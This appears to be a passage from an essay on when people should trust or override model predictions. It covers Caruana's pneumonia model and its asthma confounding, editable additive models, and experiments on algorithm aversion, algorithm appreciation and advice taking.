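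Another program produced if-then rules that were less accurate but that anyone could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics probably noticed trouble breathing and sought help sooner, and hospitals usually admitted those with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that a smaller share of them died.

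The rule fit the records, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive.

### How treatment can reverse an apparent risk

In a hypothetical example, 90% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients receive intensive care, and chance decides which patients in each group get it.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| **Intensive care** | 54 of 900 die (6%) | 3 of 100 die (3%) |
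| **Treated at home** | 30 of 100 die (30%) | 108 of 900 die (12%) |
| **All patients** | 84 of 1,000 die (8.4%) | 111 of 1,000 die (11.1%) |

*Invented deaths from pneumonia, by asthma and treatment.*

Asthma at least doubles the death rate under either treatment, but asthmatics die less often overall because most of them get the better treatment. This is confounding by treatment, in which the records mix the effect of an illness with the effect of the care it prompts.

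A model that has no information about treatment will predict an 8.4% risk of death for asthmatics. By the scoring argument in Recht's paper, this is the best possible prediction because it is the group's actual death rate. That rate reflects how doctors treat these patients now, but someone deciding whom to admit needs to know how many would die at home and how many would die in hospital. Among asthmatics, 30% would die at home and 6% in hospital, so intensive care saves 24 in every 100, compared with 9 in every 100 other patients. Ranking patients by predicted risk would give asthmatics the lowest priority for admission, even though they benefit most from it. If the hospital sent all 1,000 of them home, about 300 would die instead of 84.

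Testing the model on new patients wouldn't reveal the problem, since doctors would have treated those patients the same way. Including such patterns even makes a model more accurate, as Caruana points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. The break-even rule compares a person's confidence with the adviser's accuracy, but accuracy measured on treated patients doesn't show what would happen if treatment stopped. A doctor therefore has no reason to override her own judgment about an asthmatic patient because of it.

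The same prediction could still be right for a different use. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to set prices and reserve money for future care. It needs to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they actually get, so a model that left out asthma would be less useful to it. A triage nurse deciding who can go home needs to know how likely asthmatics would be to die without that care.

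One remedy is to record treatment and predict the risk under each option. Researchers build such models, but *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) notes that their accuracy depends on how well the effect of each treatment is estimated. In the invented table, chance decided who got intensive care, whereas real doctors pick the patients who look sickest, and may do so for reasons that nobody writes down. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026) stresses that observational data can't rule out such unrecorded influences. Sometimes every patient gets the same treatment, which leaves nothing to compare. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana describes a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, so its records can't show what happens without aspirin. Similarly, the table would have no 30% in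 it if every asthmatic had gone to intensive care.

### Why the team rejected the most accurate model

The team assumed that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the neural network had too. Caruana and colleagues list several ways the team could have repaired this, such as retraining the network without asthmatics or removing asthma from its inputs. But the team was worried because it couldn't see which other patterns needed repair. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment and did well, the network might recommend sending them home.

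The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but they could see the weight and easily change it to zero or a positive number.

The team's choice had a drawback, because a model with a lower AUC ranks patients less well, and some of those it ranks wrongly may be harmed. But the AUC was measured on treated patients, so part of the network's lead might have come from the same patterns that made it dangerous. Nobody could tell how much of the extra accuracy would have helped in deciding whom to admit, so I think the choice is easier to defend than it looks from the gap between 0.86 and 0.77.

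### A model that doctors can read and edit

By 2015, Caruana and his colleagues had a type of model that was both accurate and readable. In a generalised additive model, each feature has its own graph. The graph for age gives a number of points for every age, the graph for temperature gives points for every temperature, and so on. The model adds them to a baseline and converts the total into a probability:

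score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

In the pneumonia model, the data determine the points, whereas Burgess gave one point for each favourable fact. The graph for each feature can also curve. With a baseline of −2.2, an average patient has about a 10% chance of dying. Being 86 adds about 0.35 points, which raises the risk to 14%, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises it to at least 30%. The model also had ten graphs for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. Its AUC on the second dataset was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and Caruana reports that it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

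The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a visible graph. An expert can correct it by setting the graph to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or by redrawing it so that asthma adds risk. Because the points on each graph average zero across the training patients, deleting a graph leaves the average score unchanged. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another repair, adding a feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model. Leaving asthma out from the start is riskier because related features, such as wheezing, might then carry part of the pattern. Caruana advises keeping suspect features in during training and editing them afterwards.

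In the graphs, a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before editing the model. The 1990s team had not known about these patterns because the rule learner never produced rules about these conditions. Their fear of hidden errors was apparently justified, although nobody checked whether the old network contained these specific errors.

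Other oddities had more mundane explanations. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 because someone had entered every normal heart rate as zero, so the data contained no patients in that range.

Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen patterns that are wrong for its intended use. This is his impression as a practitioner, not a count. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that many current additive models, though meant to be readable, have graphs so irregular that practitioners can't meaningfully check them against what they know.

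### Whether seeing inside a model helps people catch its mistakes

The pneumonia story suggests that people will catch errors if they can see how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with online workers who estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's arithmetic, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom. The model used either two features or eight.

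The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the model's arithmetic corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. They were also no better at following the model on ordinary apartments, although those who saw the simple two-feature version were better at guessing its predictions. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results.

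The disadvantage disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In a fourth, half of the 800 people were warned about the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the arithmetic did worse again, but there was no clear difference among those who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

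These were lay people using one simple model, and their task was different from that of Caruana's doctors. The doctors examined a whole model before anyone used it, and had time to ask why a pattern was there. The workers had to notice a problem with one apartment while making a series of estimates. The experimenters themselves used the model's visible weights to design the trap, since they could see that it would overprice extra bathrooms. Visibility helped the people who were looking for faults in the model, but not the people who were pricing apartments with it. (Explanations shown to clinicians beside a single prediction come up later, with the radiologists.)

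### What happens when experts edit

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool for editing additive models and tried it with a physician on the same pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma. In the graph for age, risk fell sharply after 100, so they gave the oldest patients the same risk as slightly younger ones. This lowered accuracy by only 0.0004 on their sample of 5,000 patients. It affected 28 patients, and the prediction for two who had survived changed from survival to death.

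Experts don't always agree on what needs fixing. Wang and colleagues also showed seven data scientists a loan repayment model that rated people with almost no debt as slightly riskier than people with a little. Five said this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five changed it anyway, one because he didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another participant worried that a tool like this would let anyone add whatever relationship they wanted.

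In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts' objections improve predictions. Their model used 46 rules to predict when doctors could successfully take children off a ventilator. They asked 25 clinicians to judge whether each rule described children with a better or worse chance than average, then removed the rules for which the clinicians' judgments differed most from the model's predictions.

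| | AUC, same unit | AUC, another unit |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Three rules removed | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Seven rules removed | 0.810 | 0.797 |

Removing three rules helped slightly at the second unit and made no significant difference at the first. Removing seven made the model significantly worse at the first unit, and its gain at the second was no longer statistically significant. One would expect this if the most disputed rules were mostly accidents of the first unit's data and some of the others were true. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* describes an earlier study in which expert review also helped only on a different sample of data.

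The gains were too small to matter to patients, and Digitale and colleagues had no separate data for deciding how many rules to remove. They also suspect that the clinicians misjudged some rules about how long a child had been on the ventilator. The outcome depended largely on when clinicians chose to try removing the tube, so the model was partly predicting clinicians' habits. That might make the clinicians' opinions look more useful than they would be for judging what children need.

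Editing can do much more damage when the editors know less. In *Editable XAI* (2026), by Chen, Bai and colleagues, 43 university participants worked with models of income, house prices and heart disease. Accuracy on the AI's training data was 59.8% for people who could freely rewrite the rules and 78.9% for people who could only read them. In an earlier round with 14 students, most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. But Chen and colleagues had deliberately taught participants rules from a different part of the data, and on that part the edited models did better, at 71.4% against 49.5%. The edits made the models fit what the editors knew, which is an improvement only if the models' future cases resemble the ones the editors learned from.

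Some evidence for editing leaves out this drawback. In *IDEA* (2026), experts' edits corrected 38 of 100 errors, whereas written feedback to a language model corrected 12. But the experts worked only on cases the system had got wrong, so the test couldn't measure how many correct answers the same edits would have spoiled.

### When the surprising pattern is correct

How often a surprising pattern is real depends partly on how hard people look for surprises. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra access to models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, and the AI found it in 69 of 72 attempts. On models with no planted flaw, it reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 attempts. It also listed 601 relationships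 that doctors would not expect. Only 11% of these held up in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Of the listed relationships that first passed a check on the original data, 33% held up.

Suppose experts must either keep or delete a surprising pattern. If it is correct with probability *r*, keeping it brings a benefit *B* when it is right and does harm *H* when it is wrong. Keeping it is worthwhile if

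*rB* > (1 − *r*)*H*

The benefit would have to be more than eight times the harm at *r* = 11%, and about twice the harm at 33%. It may therefore be reasonable to delete a surprising pattern that nobody has checked, but a quick check can change that decision.

The harm from a mistaken edit also depends on whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. If people over 100 really do survive pneumonia better, perhaps because only unusually robust people live that long, raising their predicted risk puts a few of them in hospital unnecessarily, whereas deleting a correct warning could lead a doctor to send home a patient who then dies. The physician working with Wang and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed cases when editing a model for sepsis, but Wang and colleagues note that the preference would be different for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

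Test accuracy can't show whether an edit was right, because deleting the asthma pattern lowers it, just as deleting a true pattern usually does. The asthma pattern would also have passed Liu and Yang's test, since later asthmatics received the same good care. Comparing patients who had the same treatment is more useful. In the invented table, asthma raises the death rate both in intensive care and at home, so its apparent benefit comes from treatment. If asthmatics had also done better than other patients given the same treatment, the doctors would have had a reason to doubt their own view.

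Mistaken deletions are also hard to discover afterwards. If a hospital keeps a harmful pattern, patients may die unexpectedly and someone may investigate, but after it deletes a correct one, the model's recommendations match what doctors expect, so nothing looks wrong. The tool built by Wang and colleagues records every edit and the reason for it, so someone can at least test the deleted pattern again when records from patients who were treated differently become available.

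## Forecasting experiments: advice that differs from one's own estimate

The doctors who questioned the pneumonia model could inspect how it worked and take their time. Most people who receive a recommendation see only the recommendation itself and perhaps a record of how earlier ones turned out. Psychologists have studied this situation mainly with forecasts, because an experimenter who already knows the outcome can score both the person and the model.

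### Watching a model make mistakes

In the main task of *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants played a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about a real former student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful the student had been compared with classmates, as a percentile from 0 to 100. A statistical model also predicted each student's percentile from the same facts.

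The experimenters varied what people saw beforehand. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the right answer each time. Another group made 15 predictions of their own, with the same feedback. A third saw both sets of results, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

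The model was more accurate than the participants, though not very accurate. In the first study, which had 361 participants, the model's forecasts that determined pay were off by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' were off by 27. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by using the model's forecasts and $1.38 by using their own. In a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, the model was off by about four places and people by about eight.

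Most people who had not seen the model perform bet on it, but those who had were less likely to. The reported test results imply that, in the first study, people who had seen both forecasters were about 40 percentage points less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its results. In the largest airline study, with 1,036 participants, the gap was about 15 points. Yet 83% of the people who saw both forecasters had seen the model do better.

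Some of this loss of trust was reasonable, because people had expected too much of both the model and human forecasters. In the largest airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected a person to get 17 right, but people got about two.

Participants' estimates of the average error are harder to defend, because watching the model made people worse at judging its accuracy. People with no experience guessed that the model would miss by 5.1 places and that they themselves would miss by 8.1, which was close to the truth. People who had seen both perform thought the model missed by 6.5 places, although it had just missed by about 4.4. They correctly put their own average miss at 8.3.

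Even these estimates favoured the model, so beliefs about accuracy can't fully explain the choices. Most people who said they were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Participants also thought the model was more likely to produce a perfect forecast, so hope for a perfect human forecast doesn't explain the choices either. In the largest study, among people who rated the model's chances of a perfect forecast above their own, 63% of those who had not seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

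In the last study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and those of a stranger who had taken part earlier. Seeing the model make mistakes still made them less likely to choose it, but they bet on it more often than participants in the first study, who chose between the model and their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may resist a model more when it could replace them.

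### A small right to adjust

If people reject a model because they can't correct its mistakes, letting them change its answers might make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by asking people to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Everyone learned that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They then chose between their own forecasts and the model's, under different rules for changing the model's forecasts.

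| What people could change if they chose the model | Study 1 (288 people) | Study 2 (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% chose it | 47% chose it |
| Any 10 of its 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | – |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles worked about as well as letting them adjust by up to 10. On average, people moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles when the limit was 2, and by 5 when it was 10. A change of 1.3 can hardly matter when the typical error is 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some say in the forecast more than they wanted to fix particular errors.

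Participants who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts and earned more, because more of them used it. A third study followed 818 people through two rounds of ten forecasts, with feedback on their average error after the first round. In the second round, they chose a method and got these results:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average miss, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
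| Model, with unlimited adjustment | 20.3 |
| Model, with adjustment of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model only | 18.2 |

People chose their own methods, so the differences in the table partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. However, the experimenters randomly assigned which kind of adjustment each person could choose, and people offered limited adjustments did better than people offered unlimited ones. Those who had adjusted the model in the first round were also more willing to use it unchanged in the second (30%, against 12% of those who had been required to use its exact forecasts). But the people required to use the exact forecasts had made none of their own in the first round, so they had no evidence of how badly they might do.

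A tight limit suited this task because participants had no information beyond the model's inputs. A person with private information, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, might need to move a forecast by 40 percentiles, which a limit of 2 would prevent. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2016 paper.

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts made them use it more, but didn't necessarily help them recognise its mistakes. It would probably make a bad model more popular too. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, the adviser was either an algorithm or another person, with the same stated average error. Allowing adjustments of up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the other person from 21% to 41%.

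### The same advice with a different label

Those percentages also suggest that people don't especially dislike algorithms. More than twice as many people gave up their own forecasts for an algorithm's as for another person's when both had the same stated accuracy and neither could be adjusted. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) studied this preference. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised their estimate. Everyone doing the same task got the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

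| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' places in the pop charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether one stranger would like another on a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, many of whom study judgement, to predict the results of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the algorithm's advice a weight 0.14 lower than they gave the human advice, but the weight was 0.11 higher.

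Both labels were true, since the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, and an average is a simple algorithm. The participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm therefore had no better advice than the others. The advice was 163 pounds and the man weighed 164, so by moving closer to it they made better guesses than the others, whatever their reason for moving.

Labelling advice as algorithmic can also lead people to overpay for it. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants stock price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and peers. Participants offered the most for the algorithms' forecasts, which were no better than the others, and paid more than the advice was worth to them.

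People who appreciate algorithms can still follow them too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm that had combined the estimates of 314 people, and told others that it came from one of those people, picked at random. An average of 314 estimates is a far better guide than a single guess, so the first group should have adopted the advice almost completely (a weight near 1), while the second should have moved about halfway towards it (a weight near 0.5). The first group actually gave the advice a weight of 0.34 and the second gave it 0.24, so both groups gave it too little weight, and the shortfall was much larger for the algorithm.

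### The professionals

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online workers with 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the American government. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the chances that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online workers gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either.

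The online workers and the professionals were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but the online workers were more accurate when it was labeled as an algorithm's. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the algorithm.

This is weak evidence that experts should listen more to advice, because it depends on three events and the advice on them was not very good. On a squared-error score where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, the advice scored 0.08 for Tesla, 0.42 for Britain and 1.55 for the sanctions, which arrived two days before the deadline. The average was 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. The Tesla advice scored well only because the company fell 3,770 cars short of 80,000. If Tesla had delivered a few thousand more, the advice would have scored 1.28.

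The finding that professionals took less advice of every kind is more secure, since it doesn't depend on how the events turned out. It also suggests that they didn't resist the algorithm's advice mainly because it came from a machine.

### How aversion and appreciation fit together

The two groups of experiments differ in what people knew about the algorithm. Logg and colleagues never showed participants the algorithm's past results. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who hadn't seen such results also usually bet on the model, and that this preference weakened only after people had watched it make mistakes. Later writers often cited the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, a claim Dietvorst and colleagues had not made.

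The experiments also differ in whose judgement was the alternative to the algorithm's. To separate this from the effect of seeing past results, Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people and showed them no results. The share who bet on the algorithm was 88% when the alternative was another participant's estimate and 66% when it was their own. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm both times, but they trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's. A manager who sees an employee reject a model's advice might therefore blame distrust of computers when the employee would have been even more likely to reject a colleague's advice.

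The response to mistakes seems more specific to algorithms. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments, using questions that had a correct answer, that compared advice labelled as an algorithm's with advice labelled as a crowd of peers'. As the questions got harder, people relied more on the algorithm relative to the crowd, even after the analysis controlled for the quality of the advice. But they discounted inaccurate advice more strongly when it was labelled as the algorithm's. People who expect a computer to be accurate may take an obvious error as a sign that something is broken, whereas they expect a crowd to be somewhat wrong.

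Logg and colleagues found no link between how difficult people thought the weight-guessing task was and how much advice they took. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Bogert and colleagues, because Logg and colleagues compared how difficult different people found the same photograph, while Bogert and colleagues compared easier questions with harder ones.

Clear information about an adviser's accuracy may matter more than whether it is labeled as human or AI. In the first study of *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, the human and AI advisers were equally reliable, and participants gave the human advice more weight. In the second, where the advisers' accuracy varied and participants could see it, the preference for humans disappeared. In both studies, people gave their own information the most weight.

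Large reviews don't show a consistent preference for or against AI either. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The review attributes much of this aversion to context and study design. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes another analysis, of 163 studies, which tried to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 findings. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't require attention to their individual circumstances. This would explain why someone might accept a computer's forecast of house prices but reject its advice about a divorce.

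The two reviews can reach different results because they collected different tasks, and neither measures calibration.

### How far away the advice is

A counter-intuitive recommendation is usually far from a person's own estimate. Earlier research suggested that people give advice less weight the further it lies from their first estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments and found that people gave the most weight to advice at intermediate distances. They gave less weight to advice that was very far from their estimate or very close to it.

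Close advice can get a low weight because it confirms what a person already thinks. If the person in the earlier flight example, who guessed 400 km, had heard 405 km instead of 500, she would probably have taken this as confirmation and kept her estimate. The weight would then be 0 even though the advice had affected her. Schultze and colleagues therefore also measured confidence, which such advice can raise without changing the estimate. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* shows that when good advice mostly agrees with someone, it hardly improves accuracy because the estimate hardly changes, but it can make overconfidence worse.

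The weight of advice can also fall while the advice moves people further. Advice of 500 km moved her from 400 km to 450 km, a weight of 0.5. If she had heard 900 km and answered 500 km, the weight would be only 0.2, but she would have moved 100 km. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* reports that as advice got further away, the weight followed a curve while the distance people moved kept rising. An experimenter who reported only the weight might conclude that people ignore extreme advice, even though it changes their answers the most.

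Logg and colleagues tested whether the distance between people's first estimates and the advice affected how much they relied on it in a weight-guessing task. They found no correlation between the first estimates and reliance on the advice, but this test could easily miss an effect of distance. First guesses of 143 and 183 pounds were both 20 pounds from the advice, yet a simple correlation with the first guess treats them as opposites. It would also tend to miss a curved relationship.

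Whether people should give distant advice less weight depends on how well they know the adviser. If the typical errors of the person and the adviser are *s* and *t*, and the errors are independent, the best weight is

*s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

The formula doesn't include the distance between the two estimates, so two people who both have a typical error of 10 should average their estimates whether those are 5 apart or 50.

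But suppose there is a one in ten chance that the adviser is poor, with a typical error of 50. A large gap between the advice and one's own estimate then makes it more likely that the adviser is poor, so the best weight to give the advice falls.

| Distance between the estimates | Chance that the adviser is a good one | Best weight of advice | How far to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 0.48 | 4.8 |
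| 40 | 45% | 0.24 | 9.8 |
| 60 | 1% | 0.04 | 2.5 |

*Worked example: the person's typical error is 10; the adviser's is 10 (nine chances in ten) or 50.*

So it makes sense to discount very distant advice from an adviser of uncertain quality. The emergency doctor makes the same inference when a program surprises her. This inference doesn't explain why people also give little weight to very close advice, which fits better with their treating it as confirmation.

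The discount is too large when people overestimate their own accuracy. Suppose the person's typical error is 40, but she believes it is 10. Her estimate will often differ from a good adviser's by about 40, and she will give the advice a weight of 0.24 when about 0.9 would be best. The worse her estimates are, the more often good advice will look extreme to her. This could explain why people in the apartment-price experiment described earlier made least use of correct advice when it would have helped them most.

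### Agreement as a sign of quality

People who never learn the right answers have few ways to judge a model, and the easiest is to notice how often it agrees with them. Collins and colleagues found that people judge human speakers in a similar way, marking them down for unexpected claims. For yes/no questions, simple arithmetic shows how good a guide agreement can be. If a person is right with probability *h*, a model is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

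chance of agreement = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

| The model's accuracy | Person right 50% of the time | Person right 60% of the time | Person right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 80% | 50% | 56% | 74% |
| 95% | 50% | 59% | 86% |
| 100% | 50% | 60% | 90% |

*How often the person and the model agree.*

An excellent judge can learn a lot about a model's accuracy from how often the two agree. In the last column, the agreement rate rises from 58% to 90% as the model improves. A person who is right 60% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate model in 56% of cases and with a 95% accurate one in 59%, and would need about a thousand cases to tell the two models apart. Someone who is right half the time learns nothing from the agreement rate. On trick questions, which most people get wrong, a better model agrees with people less often.

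The bottom row shows why this test penalises a model that is more accurate than its user. A perfect model agrees with a person only when the person is right, so to someone who is right 60% of the time, it appears to be wrong 40% of the time. A model that gave all the same answers as that person, including the wrong ones, would be only 60% accurate but would appear to them to be perfect.

A company that chooses software by asking employees which product "usually gets it right" may therefore choose the one whose answers are closest to the employees' own. Testing the products on a few dozen cases with known answers would be much better, if such cases exist. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments suggest that even this might not be enough, because participants saw the right answers and still underrated the model. Showing people both forecasters' average errors side by side would probably help,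 since participants who saw the results one at a time remembered the model's average error as larger than it was.

### Advice to lower a price

The direction of a surprise can matter as well as its size. In *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues (2024) asked business students to play hosts on a website like Airbnb. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, a summary by the university where most of the team worked, describes the procedure. The 363 students learned that similar homes had rented successfully at $110 to $170 a night, and each set a price. A human or AI adviser then recommended a lower price to some and a higher one to others. The students could ask for an explanation before setting their final price.

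Every recommendation would have increased the student's expected revenue. A lower price can do this by making an empty night less likely. Suppose a home has an 80% chance of renting at $150, 95% at $135 and 98% at $120. The expected revenue is $120, $128.25 and $117.60 respectively, so a host asking either $150 or $120 would increase expected revenue by changing the price to $135.

Students were significantly less likely to accept advice to lower their price than advice to raise it. Jenkin and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The host who lowers her $150 price by $15 can see what she is giving up, but the benefit, a smaller chance of an empty night, is harder to picture. The Smith School of Business adds that people react more strongly to changes in price than to changes in probability.

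Besides loss aversion, the students may have had a more reasonable motive for rejecting advice to lower their price. They had just read that homes rented successfully at prices up to $170, so someone who had chosen $150 could reasonably doubt that a discount was needed. Advice to raise the price did not conflict with that information. The two motives call for different remedies, since a better explanation might remove the doubt but would do less about the feeling of loss.

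The advice to cut the price met less resistance when it came from the AI. The researchers suggest that people consider AI more competent at tasks based on data, which agrees with what Logg and colleagues found for labels. Because all the advice was good, however, the experiment could detect only underreliance. It can't show whether students would also have been more willing to accept a harmful price cut if an AI recommended it.

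Only about half the students asked for an explanation, and students were less likely to ask the AI than the human. Many who asked kept their original price, and Jenkin and colleagues found that asking had little effect on whether students followed the advice. The researchers suspect that people don't expect to understand an AI's explanation. If so, many of the hosts who most need persuading will never press an explanation button in a pricing tool.

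## The kitchen game: a correct tip that most players at first ignored

The students who set rental prices could judge each recommendation on its own. In many jobs, however, one decision affects the next, so good advice can look like a mistake until several steps later. It can even become a mistake if the person follows it without adjusting the rest of the plan. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, studied such advice with an online game about running a kitchen.

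Players manage a simulated chef, sous-chef and server, and try to serve four burgers in as few steps as possible. The workers must chop the meat for each burger, then cook it, then plate it. Players learn how long a worker takes to do a task only by assigning that worker to it.

| | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chef** | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **Sous-chef** | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| **Server** | 3 | 12 | 1 |

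*Steps each worker needs for one burger.*

With all three workers, the best possible result is 20 steps, and the server never cooks. After two rounds the chef leaves, and the player runs the kitchen for four more rounds with the other two. The best result is then 34 steps, and the server has to cook two of the four burgers, even though players have spent the first two rounds learning not to let the server cook.

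### Why the slow cook should cook

Suppose the chef has gone, all four burgers are chopped, and both workers can start cooking at once.

| Burgers the server cooks | Sous-chef cooks for | Server cooks for | All four are cooked after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 steps | 0 steps | 32 steps |
| 1 | 24 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps |
| 2 | 16 steps | 24 steps | 24 steps |
| 3 | 8 steps | 36 steps | 36 steps |

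Players tended to compare the server's 12 steps with the sous-chef's 8, which makes the server look like the wrong choice for any burger. But if the sous-chef cooks everything, the last burger waits 24 steps before anyone starts on it, whereas the server would have finished it at step 12.

Cooking times alone don't favour two burgers over one. The difference comes from the chopping and plating. In the best plan, both workers chop first, and then the server cooks two burgers in a row. The sous-chef keeps chopping, which he does faster than the server, then cooks the other two burgers and still has time to plate two. The gain is small, since a player can finish in 35 steps with the server cooking once, as Lee and Sinchaisri point out in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*. (The task times in the first table would allow a finish well before step 34, so the game must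 also count some time that the table leaves out.)

That one step affected players' bonuses, which were 75 cents for a round of exactly 34 steps, 35 cents for 35 or 36, and 15 cents for 37 or 38.

### How the algorithm chose one rule

A full plan would be hard to remember, so Bastani and colleagues looked for the single sentence that would help most. They did this in five steps.

1. They recorded every move of 172 people who played without advice on the kitchen that loses its chef.
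2. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning: it played the game many times and adjusted itself towards moves that led to faster finishes. Its play stood in for the best possible play.
3. They trained a second model to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the result of making move *a* in situation *s* and then playing as well as possible. Each step counts as −1, so a higher *Q* means a faster finish.
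4. They tested candidate rules on the recorded games. Wherever a rule applied, the algorithm replaced the player's move with the rule's move and noted the change in *Q*.
5. They dropped rules that seldom applied or often contradicted the network's play, merged rules about particular burgers into simpler ones, and kept the rule with the highest score.

The score of a rule is the average over recorded games of

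Σ [*Q*(*s*, the rule's move) − *Q*(*s*, the player's move)]

A mistake that delays the whole kitchen therefore scores higher than a common mistake that causes little delay. The highest-scoring rule was "server should cook twice", which was predicted to save 2.3 steps. The prediction assumes that people follow the rule and play perfectly afterwards, a strong assumption for players who have just lost their chef.

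For comparison, a simpler program favoured moves that were common in the network's games, regardless of how much each one mattered. It produced the tip "sous-chef should plate twice", which is also part of the best plan.

### What experienced players recommended

The 172 players also chose a tip for future players from a list that included the algorithm's. The most popular choice was "server should cook once", with 28% of the votes, followed by "server should never cook", with 24%. The best performers also preferred the most popular tip.

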